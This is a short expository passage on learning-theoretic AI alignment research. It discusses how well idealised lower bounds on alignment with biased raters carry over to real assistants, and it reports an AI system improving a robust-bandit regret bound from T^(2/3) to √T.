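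Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, answers the complaint that the models are too idealised by arguing that developers should avoid with real agents whatever is inefficient even for ideal ones. This argument is persuasive when the hard cases in a proof resemble real ones. Raters with a shared bias are common, so the lower bound for imperfect raters is a realistic warning. The bound based on one good action hidden among 37 trillion nearly unrelated ones is less relevant to an assistant whose possible replies have a lot in common. Idealised upper bounds need a different defence, because an algorithm that works under ideal conditions may fail under real ones.

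Commenters on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also disagree about priorities. One called work on the safety of idealised agents overrated compared with approaches that rely on automating research. Another pointed out that automated researchers would need something to work on, and suggested Kosoy's problems. This has already begun on a small scale. Kosoy and Pathak proved a regret bound of order T^(2/3) for robust bandits, mostly by themselves, and GPT-6 Astra then used their notes to improve it to √T. Over a million rounds, that lowers the bound from about 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.
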